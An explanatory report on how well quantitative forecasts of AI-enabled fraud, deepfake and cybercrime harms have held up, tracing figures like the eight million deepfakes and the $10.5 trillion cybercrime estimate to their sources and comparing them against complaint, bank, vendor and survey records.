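# How well have quantitative forecasts of AI misuse harms held up?

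## What forecasts of AI misuse harm predict, and what it takes to check one

AI misuse means deliberately using AI to harm others. Most forecasts of it concern fraud, disinformation and cybercrime. Consultancies, government agencies, security bodies and academics have published such forecasts since the late 2010s, often as a single number. For example, the research and advisory firm Gartner (2024) predicted that by 2027 "17% of total cyberattacks/data leaks will involve generative AI" (AI that produces text, images, audio or code).

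Nobody can check Gartner's prediction, even though it has a number and a date. Gartner did not define "involve", which might include a phishing email whose grammar a criminal fixed with a chatbot, or perhaps only attacks that AI largely carried out. Nobody counts all the world's cyberattacks, so the 17% is a share of an unknown total. Attacks and data leaks are also different things, since an attack can fail without leaking anything. "By 2027" could mean the start or the end of that year. Gartner also gave no method for the prediction, which took up half a sentence in a press release about how much companies would spend on security.

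Checking Gartner's forecast against different records leads to opposite conclusions. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) draws on 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. It puts the AI-enabled share of malicious breaches at about 25%, well above Gartner's figure and before the forecast's target date. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers complaints that victims sent to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). Of 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, 22,364 (2.2%) were labelled "AI related". Neither record counts "total cyberattacks", because IBM's sample leaves out every organisation that fended off its attackers, and nearly half of the FBI's complaints concern fraud, much of which few people would call a cyberattack.

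Even IBM's share is hard to compare from one year to the next. The 2025 figure was 16% of data breaches, according to ITPro's *AI breaches aren't just a scare story any more*. The 2026 figure is a quarter of *malicious* breaches, and IBM announced a 56% rise, which is what a move from 16% to 25% would give. IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026) gives the same study's result as "more than one in four organisations" reporting AI-generated attacks. A share of organisations can differ a good deal from a share of breaches, because one organisation can have several breaches.

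The rest of this report is about how well forecasts like Gartner's have held up and how a reader can tell. Much of the difficulty in judging them comes from not knowing what their numbers measure.

### Four things a forecast can predict

In an invented example, a criminal emails the accounts clerk of a small manufacturer, posing as a supplier with new bank details. This is business email compromise, a fraud in which a criminal poses by email as an executive or supplier to obtain a payment. When the clerk hesitates, the criminal makes three deepfakes (here, AI-made audio clips in the voice of the firm's director) and plays one over the phone. The clerk then sends $100,000.

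A forecast might concern a **proxy**, a quantity that people count in place of harm because it is easier to count. This fraud adds three to a tally of deepfakes, although two of the clips did nothing, and adds none to a tally of newly catalogued software flaws, another common proxy. A proxy can rise sharply without much harm following. In 2022 Europol, the EU's police agency, passed on an expert estimate that as much as 90% of online content may be synthetic by 2026. In the same report, as Harrison quoted it in *Experts*, Europol noted that people mostly make synthetic media for gaming, to improve services or to improve quality of life. The share of online content that is synthetic can also differ from the share that people see. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) cites an analysis by the firm Graphite in which AI had written only 14% of the articles that ranked in Google search.

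Other forecasts concern **total harm in a category**, such as all reported fraud losses. The hypothetical fraud adds $100,000 to that total whether or not the criminal used AI. Losses reported to IC3 totaled $20.877 billion in 2025, up 26% from the year before.

**Harm in which AI was involved** is a narrower quantity. The fraud adds $100,000 to it if someone works out that the director's voice was fake, and nothing otherwise. Attribution means deciding which recorded harm involved AI, and whether AI caused it. The FBI put AI-related losses at $893 million in 2025, about 4% of the total. Investment scams made up $632 million of that, while losses from all investment scams, with or without AI, were more than $8.6 billion. The FBI took the gap as a sign that many victims do not realise how much AI may be involved. That is plausible, but the gap would also appear if most investment scams did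 not use AI. It is impossible to tell from the complaints alone how much each explanation contributes.

Finally, measuring **harm that AI caused** requires a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened without AI. Suppose four of ten clerks who hesitated like this one would have paid after an ordinary follow-up call. The expected loss without voice cloning is then $40,000, so AI caused $60,000 of the $100,000 on average, a figure that no court file or bank statement contains.

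| What the forecast predicts | What the invented fraud adds | What a checker has to know |
|---|---|---|
| A proxy (deepfakes) | 3 | How many clips exist |
| Total harm in a category | $100,000 | That the victim reported a loss |
| Harm in which AI was involved | $100,000 or $0 | Whether the voice was fake |
| Harm that AI caused | $60,000 on average | What the clerk would have done otherwise |

The rows are easy to confuse. In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, a January 2024 assessment of the following two years, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of cyber operations "will indicate" that attackers have harnessed AI effectively. But such increases were under way long before attackers had much AI to use. Losses reported to IC3 more than doubled from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, and ChatGPT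 was released only in the last weeks of that period. A rising total could come from AI making crime worse, but also from more people holding cryptocurrency or more victims filing complaints.

The 2025 totals are weak evidence of what caused losses to rise. Reported losses rose by about $4.3 billion that year, and losses labelled AI-related equal about a fifth of that increase. The FBI did not record the label in 2023 or 2024, so it is unclear how much of the AI-related loss was new. It is also unclear how much AI-assisted fraud went unlabelled.

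Uplift is the usual term for how much AI increases harm, or success at a harmful task, over what would have happened without it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a paper on measuring uplift, defines harmful capability uplift as the marginal advantage a determined user gains from a model relative to the open documents, search engines and ordinary software already available. The comparison matters because a criminal without a chatbot can still use Google, templates and accomplices.

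Uplift can be expressed as a difference or a ratio, which in the invented fraud are $60,000 and 2.5. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a ratio for the volume of attacks. It multiplies the number of attackers by the number of attempts each makes, then divides the result with AI by the result without it. In the paper's models, this ratio fell below one for one group, elite state spies using current AI.

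Organisations use "uplift" to mean different things. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that the research institute RAND applies the term to any gain in human performance from access to AI, the UK AI Safety Institute to help for bad actors in real-world harmful tasks, and OpenAI, which rarely uses the term, to changes between versions of a model. The paper also warns that AI use and an outcome can occur together without one causing the other. Its example is an organisation that adopts AI and then improves, perhaps for other reasons. Similarly, if a gang adopts AI and then steals more, AI may not be the cause.

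The counterfactual also has to specify who goes without AI. The NCSC expected defenders' use of AI to offset some of the threat. Removing AI only from criminals would therefore give a different estimate of the harm it adds than also removing it from banks and email filters. The second estimate could be negative, meaning that AI prevented more harm than it caused.

### The forms a forecast takes

Many of the best-known forecasts are **single numbers**, such as the consultancy Deloitte's $40 billion for US fraud losses. A single number will almost never be exactly right, so it makes sense to measure how far off it was. Relative error is the forecast minus the outcome, divided by the outcome. If someone forecasts $50 million in losses and $40 million occur, the relative error is 10 ÷ 40, so the forecast is 25% too high. A forecast of a positive quantity can be too low by at most 100% but too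 high by any amount. As a result, a forecast of half the outcome scores −50% and one of double the outcome scores +100%, though each is off by a factor of two.

A **prediction interval** is more informative. It gives a range that the forecaster expects to contain the outcome with a stated probability, such as 90%. One miss proves little, because a good 90% interval should miss one time in ten. A better test is coverage, the share of many intervals that contained their outcomes. If six of a forecaster's ten 90% intervals contain the outcome, coverage is 60%. If each interval really had a 90% chance of containing its outcome, and the outcomes were independent, six or fewer hits would occur only about one time in eighty, so this forecaster was very probably overconfident. Overconfidence is the more common error. Chatfield (1998) observed in *Prediction Intervals* that intervals tend to be too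 narrow, partly because models fit past data better than they predict new data. Intervals can also be too wide to be useful, such as one from zero to a trillion dollars.

A **scenario** is a projection that applies only if its stated assumptions hold, and it has no probability attached. "If criminals adopt voice cloning as fast as they adopted email, losses will triple" is a scenario. If the assumption fails, the forecaster was neither right nor wrong, so the first step in checking a scenario is to see whether its assumption came true. Other kinds of forecast can also depend on assumptions. The NCSC, for example, stated in 2024 that its whole assessment assumed no significant breakthrough in transformative AI. People who quote a forecast can easily leave out such conditions.

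Government bodies often prefer a **probability word**. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives approximate probability ranges for seven phrases. "Unlikely" means 25–35%, "realistic possibility" 40% to just under 50%, and "almost certain" 95% or more. Analysts use these words so that readers do not think a judgement is more precise than it is. Under the guidance, they should avoid phrases like "Y might happen", which imply a judgement without making clear what it is.

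The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, uses this scale. It rates fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks as "unlikely" to 2027, which means a 25–35% chance. One such attack would not refute the rating, because five to seven of every twenty events rated "unlikely" should occur. Testing probability words, like testing intervals, therefore requires a batch of forecasts. Checking this forecast also requires a clear definition of "advanced".

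They also cover only how sure the forecaster is. In the same document the NCSC judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the frequency and intensity of cyber threats. Either a 1% rise or a tenfold rise would fulfil that forecast. Gartner's forecast gives a size but no indication of confidence. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that forecasts should state sizes, because a prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to falsify than one that it will rise tenfold, and if the yearly figures don't show a tenfold rise, the forecasters know to look for their mistake.

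### Five questions, and the trend to beat

Five questions, taken in this order, do most of the work of checking a forecast.

1. *Who first said it?* Wording hardens as people repeat it. The experts whom Europol cited thought that "as much as" 90% of content "may" be synthetic. By May 2024 the Norwegian fact-checker Faktisk was assessing a claim that 90% of all online content *will* be AI-generated, and it rated the claim "not verifiable", according to a record in the database CIMPLE Explorer.
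2. *What exactly does it predict?* This covers which of the four quantities, where, and by when. Ideally the forecaster also gave a resolution criterion, a stated rule that decides whether the forecast came true.
3. *Which record can test it?* The best kind is an outcome series, a regularly published record such as yearly reported losses, that counts the same thing the forecaster meant.
4. *What would a simple continuation of the past trend have predicted?*
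5. *How much of the outcome is due to AI?*

People skip the fourth question most easily, because a forecast close to the outcome looks like a success even without a comparison. The textbook page *Some simple forecasting methods* treats simple methods as benchmarks and calls any new method that fails to beat them "not worth considering". These benchmarks are hard to beat. *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* (2012) cites evidence that even assuming things will not change is often accurate.

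For losses that have grown for years, a fairer benchmark is that they keep growing at the same pace. This pace is usually measured by the compound annual growth rate, the constant yearly percentage growth that would take a starting value to an end value. Over n years, it equals the nth root of the ratio of the end value to the start value, minus one. If a country's fraud losses go from $100 million to $144 million in two years, the ratio is 1.44, its square root is 1.2, and the rate is 20% a year. Two more years at that rate give about $207 million. If a consultancy had forecast $300 million for that date and the outcome was $220 million, its forecast would have been 36% too high and the trend 6% too low, so the consultancy's analysis would have made the prediction less accurate than extending the trend.

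A benchmark based on a trend depends heavily on the years used to calculate it. Losses reported to IC3 grew by about 27% a year from 2022 to 2024, and one more year at that rate would have given $21.1 billion for 2025, within about 1% of what the FBI recorded. The 2020 to 2022 growth rate, about 57% a year, would have given $26 billion. Anyone using a trend as the benchmark has to choose the period by some rule other than which one fits best afterwards.

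A good fit to the trend also does not mean that AI added nothing. Criminals were already using AI in 2023 and 2024, so the trend and any projection from it include whatever AI added in those years.

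## Tracing a forecast to its source

Finding out who first produced a number means following its citations backwards. At each step, it helps to write down the exact wording, what the number counts, whether it describes the past or the future, and the source cited. The trail ends with someone who either explains how they got the number or gives no source.

### Eight million deepfakes

The claim that people shared eight million deepfakes in 2025 first appeared early that year in *Innovating to detect deepfakes and protect the public*, a UK government case study about a unit that connects police and officials with technology companies. The wording became firmer with each repetition, first in the government's *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats* on 5 February 2026, then in its *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes* two weeks later, and then in the local press, for example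 in West Midlands News' *UK leads global fight against deepfake threat*.

| When | Who | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | UK government | "a projected eight million will be shared in 2025" |
| 5 February 2026 | UK government | "are estimated to have been shared" |
| 19 February 2026 | UK government | "around eight million deepfakes were shared" |
| 2026 | West Midlands News | "more than eight million" |

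Most likely, nobody counted deepfakes between the first row and the second, and someone put the projection into the past tense after the year ended. Neither government page from 2026 mentions a count, a method or a source. A real count at the end of 2025 would also probably have differed from the round eight million that the government had projected a year earlier. Khalil (2025), in *Deepfake Statistics 2026*, a page that the security firm DeepStrike last updated in November 2026, writes that no authoritative system counts every deepfake on the internet, and calls the eight million "an estimate rather than a count".

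Anyone who compared the 2025 projection with the 2026 statement would find a relative error of zero, and might conclude that the government had made a perfect forecast.

The other number in the claim, 500,000 deepfakes in 2023, is easier to trace. On 30 May 2023, *Deepfaking it* (Ulmer and Tong, 2023), a Reuters article about the coming US election, reported an estimate by DeepMedia, a company working on tools to detect synthetic media. DeepMedia expected people to share about 500,000 video and voice deepfakes on social media worldwide that year. Seven months of the year remained, so this baseline was also a forecast, and the sixteenfold increase that people quote compares two forecasts.

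DeepMedia did have some data. It told Reuters that people had posted three times as many video deepfakes and eight times as many voice deepfakes so far that year as in the same period of 2022. The article does not explain how the company found them.

The scope of the number also changed. DeepMedia's estimate covered video and voice on social media. The government's page of 5 February 2026 defines deepfakes as fake "images, videos and audio" and does not limit them to social media. Still images are quick to make, so a total that includes them in 2025 but not in 2023 could rise steeply even if nothing else changed.

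The eight million has no such trail. The government's case study gives no source for it, and DeepMedia's estimate in the Reuters article stops at 2023. There is a simple way to get the number, though. People have claimed since at least 2020 that the number of deepfakes doubles every six months. In June of that year the detection company Sensity, formerly called Deeptrace, had found 49,081 deepfake videos online. The Hindu reported that the number had doubled since January, and Discover Magazine's *Deepfakes* that the numbers were "doubling nearly every six months". From 2023 to 2025 there is room for four such doublings:

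500,000 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 8,000,000

The match is exact, but no source confirms that anyone calculated the figure this way. *The Emerging Threat Landscape*, a paper that promotes the detection technology of the firm Proofly, comes closest. It gives DeepMedia's 500,000, then the eight million, and adds that the rise is "consistent with deepfakes doubling every six months". That could be how someone made the projection, or the writers may just have noticed that the arithmetic fits. The paper gives no references. It also mentions an event from April 2025, so at least this version is later than the government's case study and cannot be its source. Someone could also have reached the same number by assuming fourfold growth a year, as a middle value between DeepMedia's threefold and eightfold. The derivation from six-month doubling is therefore an inference, though a fairly likely one.

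If the inference is right, the projection depends on a growth rate that was probably out of date. Doubling every six months from June 2020 would have taken Sensity's count from 49,081 videos to about 3.1 million by June 2023. DeepMedia expected about a sixth of that for the whole of 2023, even with voice clips included. The comparison is rough, because Sensity counted the videos it could find online at one time, while DeepMedia estimated how many deepfakes people would share in a year. Another estimate also implies slower growth. According to UNRIC's *Artificial intelligence*, a page from the United Nations' information centre for Western Europe, deepfake videos were 550% more prevalent in 2023 than in 2019. That is 6.5 times as many after four years, whereas doubling every six months would have given 256 times as many. At the slower pace, 500,000 deepfakes in 2023 would have become about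 1.3 million in 2025.

None of this shows that the projection of eight million was too high. In *1,500% Surge in Deepfakes*, Colman, the head of the detection company Reality Defender, called the number small compared to what the company observed. Khalil describes a dataset from the voice-technology firm Resemble AI that links 3.46 million synthetic files to 821 attacks in the first half of 2026. A single high-volume tool made much of that output, so a yearly total could change by millions depending on whether the person counting knows about one tool. The projection remains unresolved, and it is not evidence of how fast deepfakes spread.

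### Ninety percent of online content

Europol's 90% figure came from experts, so it did not originate in the 2022 report. The likeliest origin is Nina Schick, who published a book about deepfakes in 2020. Thin evidence for this comes from the CIMPLE Explorer record of Faktisk's fact-check, which lists names and topics from the article. Software apparently picked them out, since they include "Sine wave" and "Volt-ampere". One of the names is Conrad Schick, a nineteenth-century architect. The software probably found the surname in the article and matched it to the wrong person. Even so, this would not show how Nina Schick or another expert arrived at 90%.

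As people repeated the number, they dropped its hedges and also changed its source or date. The version that Faktisk checked attributed the estimate to Europol itself. IBTimes UK's *Celebrity Deepfake Scams Explode as AI Passes 8M Files* kept "as much as" and "could", but also turned the experts' estimate into a warning from Europol. The image-verification company Truepic still credited the experts but changed the date, writing that 90% of digital content online "will be synthetic or generated by AI" by 2025. A reader who saw only Truepic's version would have checked the forecast a year early and mistaken an upper limit for a prediction.

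Faktisk tried to verify the claim well over a year before its due date and could not. It would have much the same trouble in December 2026, because "online content" has no defined unit of measurement. Suppose a website holds nine product descriptions written by AI and one two-hour film shot by people. AI made 90% of the items, but almost none of the data and perhaps very little of what visitors spend their time on. Number of items, amount of data and visitors' time are all reasonable ways to measure AI's share of the content.

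Measurements exist for some kinds of content. Graphite's 14% covers only articles that ranked in Google search, so it is the figure to use for what people find when they search. The firm put the AI-written share of all newly published English-language articles at about half, which is a better measure of what people add to the web. Neither figure covers other online content, such as videos, images and social media posts.

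Such measurements also depend on software that guesses whether AI wrote a text, and the software makes mistakes in both directions. The share of articles it flags is

flagged share = (true AI share × chance of flagging an AI article) + (true human share × chance of flagging a human article)

Suppose, with invented error rates, that a detector catches 90% of AI articles and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If it flags 14% of a sample, the true AI share is about 11%. If the detector missed more AI articles, the true share would be higher. But for the true share to be 90%, the detector would have to miss 84% of AI articles, even if it never flagged a human one. Mixed texts are a harder problem. Many people draft an article themselves and have a chatbot rewrite it, or do the reverse, and a detector has to put the result in one category.

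For written articles, then, 90% looks much too high. For online content as a whole nobody has a measurement that could settle it.

Even a confirmed 90% synthetic share would be weak evidence about misuse. A site might have 1,000 items, all made by people, including ten scams. If users add 9,000 harmless articles written with AI, the synthetic share rises from zero to 90%, but the number of scams stays at ten and their share of the site falls from 1% to 0.1%. If the scammers instead remake their ten items with AI and fool twice as many people, harm doubles while the synthetic share hardly changes.

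Deepfakes are closer to misuse than synthetic content in general. UNRIC puts pornography at 98% of deepfake videos online, and much of it shows people who did not consent. But the category also includes work like a 2019 film, described by Discover Magazine, in which a fake Richard Nixon mourns the Apollo 11 astronauts. Its makers wanted to teach viewers how convincing such fakes can be. The harm per file also varies widely. Biometric Update's *UK government declares deepfakes ‘greatest challenge of the online age’* reports that the engineering firm Arup lost $25 million after an employee joined a video call with deepfakes of company executives. That call would add a handful of files to a total of eight million.

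### Signs that a number has lost its source

A missing method is the easiest sign to spot. For comparison, Biometric Update's *UK faces down threat of deepfakes that demean, defraud, disinform* reported in 2024 that the advocacy group My Image, My Choice had found over 276,000 nonconsensual intimate deepfake videos on the most popular sites for such videos. This number is far smaller and narrower than eight million, but it comes with a place, a type of file and a date, so someone else could try to repeat the count.

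When a page restates a forecast as fact, signs of the original forecast often remain on the same page. Longterm Wiki's *Deepfake Statistics 2025* preserves a copy of DeepStrike's page from September 2025. In one bullet point, deepfake files "surged" to eight million in 2025, but the graphic below it reads "8M projected files", and the year still had almost four months left. The IBTimes UK headline also presents AI passing eight million files as fact, while the article gives only a projection. It is worth reading past the headline and looking for older copies of a page before accepting that something has already happened.

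Changes of unit are harder to notice because the number stays the same. DeepStrike's 2025 page gives a 3,000% rise in *fraud attempts* in 2023. *The Emerging Threat Landscape* applies a 3,000% increase to all *deepfakes circulating online*, in a sentence that also gives a sixteenfold increase, which is 1,500%. The two 3,000% figures probably have the same origin. Counts based on a real method can also appear in conflicting versions. Bright Defense's *Deepfake Statistics* credits Resemble AI with 2,031 "verified" incidents in the third quarter of 2025, while Khalil gives the firm's total for the whole year as 1,567 "verified unique" incidents. Perhaps Resemble AI later merged several reports of the same event.

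Growth rates are a good place to look for this kind of mistake because anyone can recalculate them. A rise from 500,000 to eight million deepfakes in two years is 300% annual growth. A computer scientist writing in Fortune (2025) gave the same two totals but described annual growth as "nearing 900%", which would have led to almost 50 million deepfakes in 2025. The marketing agency Spiralytics gave the same totals with annual growth nearing 1,500%, which would have led to almost 128 million. Spiralytics seems to have mistaken two-year growth for annual growth. The 900% may come from a separate claim about deepfake videos, which also appears in Ceartas' *Global Deepfake Statistics & Impact* (2025).

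Finally, citations can lead to each other, or to a page that does not contain the number. The Fortune article credited the eight million to DeepStrike, but Khalil, who wrote the DeepStrike page, now says the page only repeated the UK government's estimate and other writers then credited it to DeepStrike. Bright Defense credits "DeepMedia via Reuters", but the Reuters article has no figure for 2025. DeepMedia may have published one elsewhere, so the number could still be DeepMedia's even if the citation is wrong. Cyprus Mail's *Britain to work with Microsoft to build deepfake detection system* (2026) attributes the estimate to "government figures", which makes it sound like an official statistic.

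The number appears at DeepStrike, in a newspaper and in a parliamentary briefing, but shared phrasing suggests that all three trace back to one source. The European Parliament's *Children and deepfakes*, for instance, has "A projected 8 million deepfakes will be shared in 2025, up from 500 000", almost word for word the sentence in the UK case study. When the earliest source found gives no method, as here, the safest way to quote the number is in its earliest form: in early 2025 the UK government projected that eight million deepfakes would be shared that year and did not explain how it reached that figure.

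## Choosing the record that shows what happened

Every record of fraud and cybercrime leaves out some harm or counts harm that did not occur. Which of these errors a record contains depends mostly on who collects the data and how.

### Five kinds of record

Victim complaints are the easiest record to find. Agencies such as the FBI and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) publish yearly totals of the losses people report to them. The main problem is that these totals are too low, because most victims never complain. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a review of 27 estimates for the research organisation GovAI, collects several reporting rates. The head of the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) thought in 2016 that 10–12% of US victims complained, Britain's National Crime Agency estimates around 14%, and businesses seem to report 10–18% of cases.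 Complaints can also overstate losses, since people usually file them early and may get money back later. In certain domestic cases of business email compromise, the FBI has frozen or recovered roughly 70% of the money.

Banks know about some victims who never complain to the police, and they can check a claimed loss against the payment itself. In Britain the trade body UK Finance publishes yearly fraud totals from its members. Bank figures still tend to understate losses, because banks often cannot follow money that leaves as cash, gift cards or cryptocurrency, and they only count cases that the customer or the bank has recognised as fraud. Reported losses can also rise without any increase in fraud if a government makes banks refund victims, because more customers then have a reason to come forward.

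Incident databases built from news hold the cases that journalists or companies made public. They miss most small cases, so they undercount incidents, but those they include are unusually costly. Lukosiute and colleagues describe how extrapolating from them can go wrong. In 2018 RAND took about 900 incidents from one such database, calculated the fraction of revenue each victim had lost, and applied those fractions to whole sectors of the world economy. This gave $22.5 trillion, about 22% of world output. RAND meant this as the value at risk, but people often cite its estimates as the cost of cybercrime. These databases also grow when journalists become more interested in a subject, so they are a poor guide to whether deepfake scams, for example, are becoming more common.

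Security vendors publish counts of the attacks their products detect. These counts include attempts that hurt nobody and leave out attacks that the products missed. They also depend on how many customers the vendor has. If a vendor blocks ten scam emails per customer every year and grows from one million customers to two million, its count doubles although nobody faces more scams. Dividing by the number of customers corrects for this, but vendors don't always publish that number. Vendors also have an incentive to make the threat look large.

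Firms like Chainalysis produce more careful detection counts by tracing payments to cryptocurrency wallets they have linked to criminals. These counts tend to be low because, as Marrinan (2026) explains in *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity*, such firms report only what they can prove with more than 99% accuracy. The firms also revise their counts for years. In *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report*, Chainalysis raised its total for crypto crime in 2023 from $24.2 billion to $46.1 billion. A forecast of $40 billion would have looked 65% too high against the first figure and 13% too low against the second.

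The remaining kind of record is the population survey, which asks a random sample of people or businesses what they lost. Surveys avoid the main fault of complaint records because they can reach victims who told nobody, but they have another serious problem.

### How one answer can add $10 billion

Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, showed how much a survey of losses can depend on one person. Imagine a survey of 1,000 people that stands for a population of 200 million. Each respondent represents 200,000 people, so if one of them falsely claims to have lost $50,000, the estimate rises by

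$50,000 × 200,000 = $10 billion

even if the other 999 all tell the truth. A bigger survey doesn't remove this bias. With 10,000 respondents one false claim adds only $1 billion, but there will be about ten times as many false claims.

Understated losses in a survey are unlikely to cancel out overstated ones. A victim can understate a loss by at most its full amount, but anyone can overstate by any amount. Also, far more people could invent a loss than could hide one. If 1% of the population are victims and another 1% make up losses, half of the losses in the survey could be fictional.

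The problem is worse because real losses are concentrated in few victims. Florêncio and Herley model this with a Pareto distribution, which economists also use for wealth. The share *W* of all losses that falls on the top fraction *P* of people is

*W* = *P*^((α − 2)/(α − 1))

where α is a number above 2, and the closer it is to 2, the more concentrated the losses are. For US wealth α is about 2.32, so the top 1% own 0.01^0.24, or about a third. Now suppose that 2% of 1,000 respondents are victims and that their losses are as concentrated as US wealth. There are 20 victims, and one of them will account for about half of the estimate.

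A 2006 FTC survey of nearly 5,000 people put the cost of identity theft at $15.6 billion, after the FTC discarded two answers that would have added $37.3 billion. One respondent had tried to report $999,999 of stolen intellectual property as identity theft. With the two discarded answers, the estimate would have been $52.9 billion, close to the estimates Florêncio and Herley give for 2004 ($47 billion) and 2008 ($54 billion). A few large answers may have driven those two estimates as well. That seems at least as likely as identity theft really falling by two thirds and then more than tripling.

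Florêncio and Herley conclude that cybercrime surveys can't be trusted at all. I would not infer from this that every survey overstates losses.

When losses are this concentrated, a small sample usually includes none of the biggest victims, so its estimate is too low. In the wealth example, only about one in ten surveys of 1,000 people would include anyone from the richest 0.01%, who own 11% of all wealth. Lukosiute and colleagues have a similar worry about the UK government's survey of businesses, which got cost data from fewer than 80 large firms. The average could depend heavily on whether one of those firms happened to be a giant employer.

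Surveys estimate the number of victims better than the amount lost, because someone who falsely claims to have lost $50,000 adds only one to the count of victims. But if victims are five times as likely as other people to respond, the estimated number of victims will be about five times too high. For the amount lost, Florêncio and Herley suggest comparing the mean with the median. The mean is just over four times the median for US wealth, which is already concentrated enough that researchers need to sample the rich separately. Florêncio and Herley recommend discarding any survey that does not publish both its method and some measure of how concentrated the losses are.

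Losses are concentrated in complaint data as well. In one year's IC3 data, the mean loss was $5,580 and the median was $575, a ratio of almost ten. If losses followed a Pareto distribution with that ratio, the 1% of complainants with the largest losses would account for 78% of the money lost.

### Adjusting for losses that nobody reported

Complaints leave out most losses, so several organisations scale up the reported total. The basic method is to divide reported losses by the share of losses that victims report. If victims report $1 billion and this is a tenth of what they lost, the true figure is $10 billion.

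The FTC publishes a low and a high estimate of fraud losses because the share that people report is so uncertain. People aged 60 and over reported losing $2.4 billion to fraud in 2024. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says*, the FTC estimates that they actually lost between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion. The low estimate implies that they reported about 24% of their losses, and the high estimate about 3%. For all ages, the high estimate is $195.9 billion, according to PYMNTS' *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says*.

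Assumptions about how many large losses are reported can produce a range this wide on their own. Suppose that $250 million of the $2.4 billion came from small losses, and that victims reported only 3% of those. Small losses would then total about $8.3 billion. The overall total would be about $10.5 billion if victims reported every large loss, and $80 billion if they reported only 3% of large losses too. The inputs are invented, but the real uncertainty is similar, since people who lose their savings may be more likely to report the loss, or less likely because they are ashamed.

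The Consumer Federation of America's report *The Scam Economy* multiplies the FBI's 2025 total by 7.1 to get $148.2 billion. In *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), the group applies the same multiplier to the losses that the FBI labelled AI-related and gets $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud. The multiplier corrects for victims who did not complain, but not for victims who complained without realising that the criminal had used AI.

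The choice of record can decide whether a forecast looks too high or too low. The table tests an invented forecast that Americans would lose $50 billion in 2024. The survey figure uses the inputs of Lukosiute and colleagues, who adjusted a 2020 survey of about 10,000 American adults for inflation and for crimes it left out.

| Record of US losses in 2024 | Losses | Error of a $50 billion forecast |
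|---|---|---|
| Complaints to IC3 | $16.6 billion | +201% |
| Survey of individuals, scaled up | $55 billion | −9% |
| IC3 complaints × 7.1 | $118 billion | −58% |
| FTC's high estimate | $196 billion | −74% |

These records cover slightly different crimes, and the survey figure is uncertain because it assumes that the survey covered 30% of cybercrime against individuals. Lukosiute and colleagues also give a coverage figure of 14% for 2024, which would raise the losses to about $117 billion.

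It is usually fairest to test a forecast against the record it started from. If a forecast starts from reported losses, it should be tested against reported losses, even though they are too low. Under-reporting matters less for growth than for levels, because a record that captures 10% of losses every year still shows the right growth rate. But if the share captured rises from 10% to 12%, recorded losses rise by 20% even if actual losses stay the same.

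The right record also depends on whether the forecast is about the number of cases or the money lost. According to FTC testimony from 2026, impostor scams were the most frequently reported fraud in 2025, with over a million reports and $3.5 billion in losses. Investment scams cost victims more than twice as much.

An official estimate of total losses would make these choices easier, but the US does not have one. GAO, Congress's auditor, recommended that agencies develop a government-wide estimate of scams, and the FBI disagreed.

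### The $10.5 trillion forecast

Some forecasts are so broad that no record can settle them. The best-known is that cybercrime, with or without AI, would cost the world $10.5 trillion a year by 2025. The research company Cybersecurity Ventures first published it on 13 November 2020. Its founder, Morgan (2020), in *Cybercrime To Cost The World $10.5 Trillion Annually By 2025*, assumed growth of 15% a year. Starting from the $6 trillion that the company had predicted for 2021, four years of growth give the number:

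$6 trillion × 1.15⁴ = $10.5 trillion

The forecast's starting value is a bigger problem than its growth rate. Losses reported to IC3 grew much faster than the forecast, by about 38% a year from 2020 to 2025. The $6 trillion was a prediction from 2016, based on a supposed cost of $3 trillion in 2015. CyberCrime & Doing Time's *Say $6 Trillion Again ... I DARE you* (2021), a blog post, traces the $3 trillion to a Microsoft article that credited the World Economic Forum. But the Forum's 2014 report, written with the consultancy McKinsey, had described a scenario. If attackers outpaced defenders, new regulations and company policies might slow innovation, and the economy could miss out on about $3 trillion in total by 2020. That is a loss of possible future growth over six years, not the cost of cybercrime in 2015. If the 2015 cost had been $300 billion, the forecast growth would have led to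 about $1 trillion in 2025.

Morgan's definition of cost includes stolen money, fraud, embezzlement, destroyed data, lost productivity, stolen intellectual property, disruption, investigation, repair and damage to reputation. Some of these overlap, such as disruption and lost productivity, and nobody keeps a worldwide record of most of them. *Cybercrime To Cost The World $12.2 Trillion Annually By 2031* (Braue, 2025), written for Cybersecurity Ventures, repeated the $10.5 trillion figure but quoted Morgan adding legal costs, possibly regulatory fines, and "other factors" to the definition. The broader definition should have raised the total. Braue also cut the expected growth rate to 2.5% a year, partly because "there is only so much money to steal". It seems unlikely that rapid growth stopped just as costs reached the predicted amount.

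Morgan defended the company's numbers in *McAfee Vastly Underestimates The Cost Of Cybercrime* (2020). He pointed out that no official body measures the cost of cybercrime, and wrote that media outlets, governments and universities had "consistently corroborated" his company's data, but most of his examples are of organisations repeating it. He also wrote that the World Economic Forum's $3 trillion "aligned" with his predictions, although they were apparently based on that number. His criticism of the security firm McAfee is fairer. McAfee had estimated $1 trillion from a survey of 1,500 companies, and Florêncio and Herley's argument gives good reason to distrust such an estimate, though the weakness of McAfee's number doesn't make $10.5 trillion any more likely.

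More recently, Cybersecurity Ventures has argued that the figure includes "cascading economic ripple effects", such as halted supply chains and lost investor confidence, and has described the projection as "a call to action". These effects are real and most records leave them out, but the company does not seem to have measured them. In August 2026, its *Cybercrime Statistics Worldwide* still presented the 2025 figure as a prediction, reached by "compounding upward" from earlier figures.

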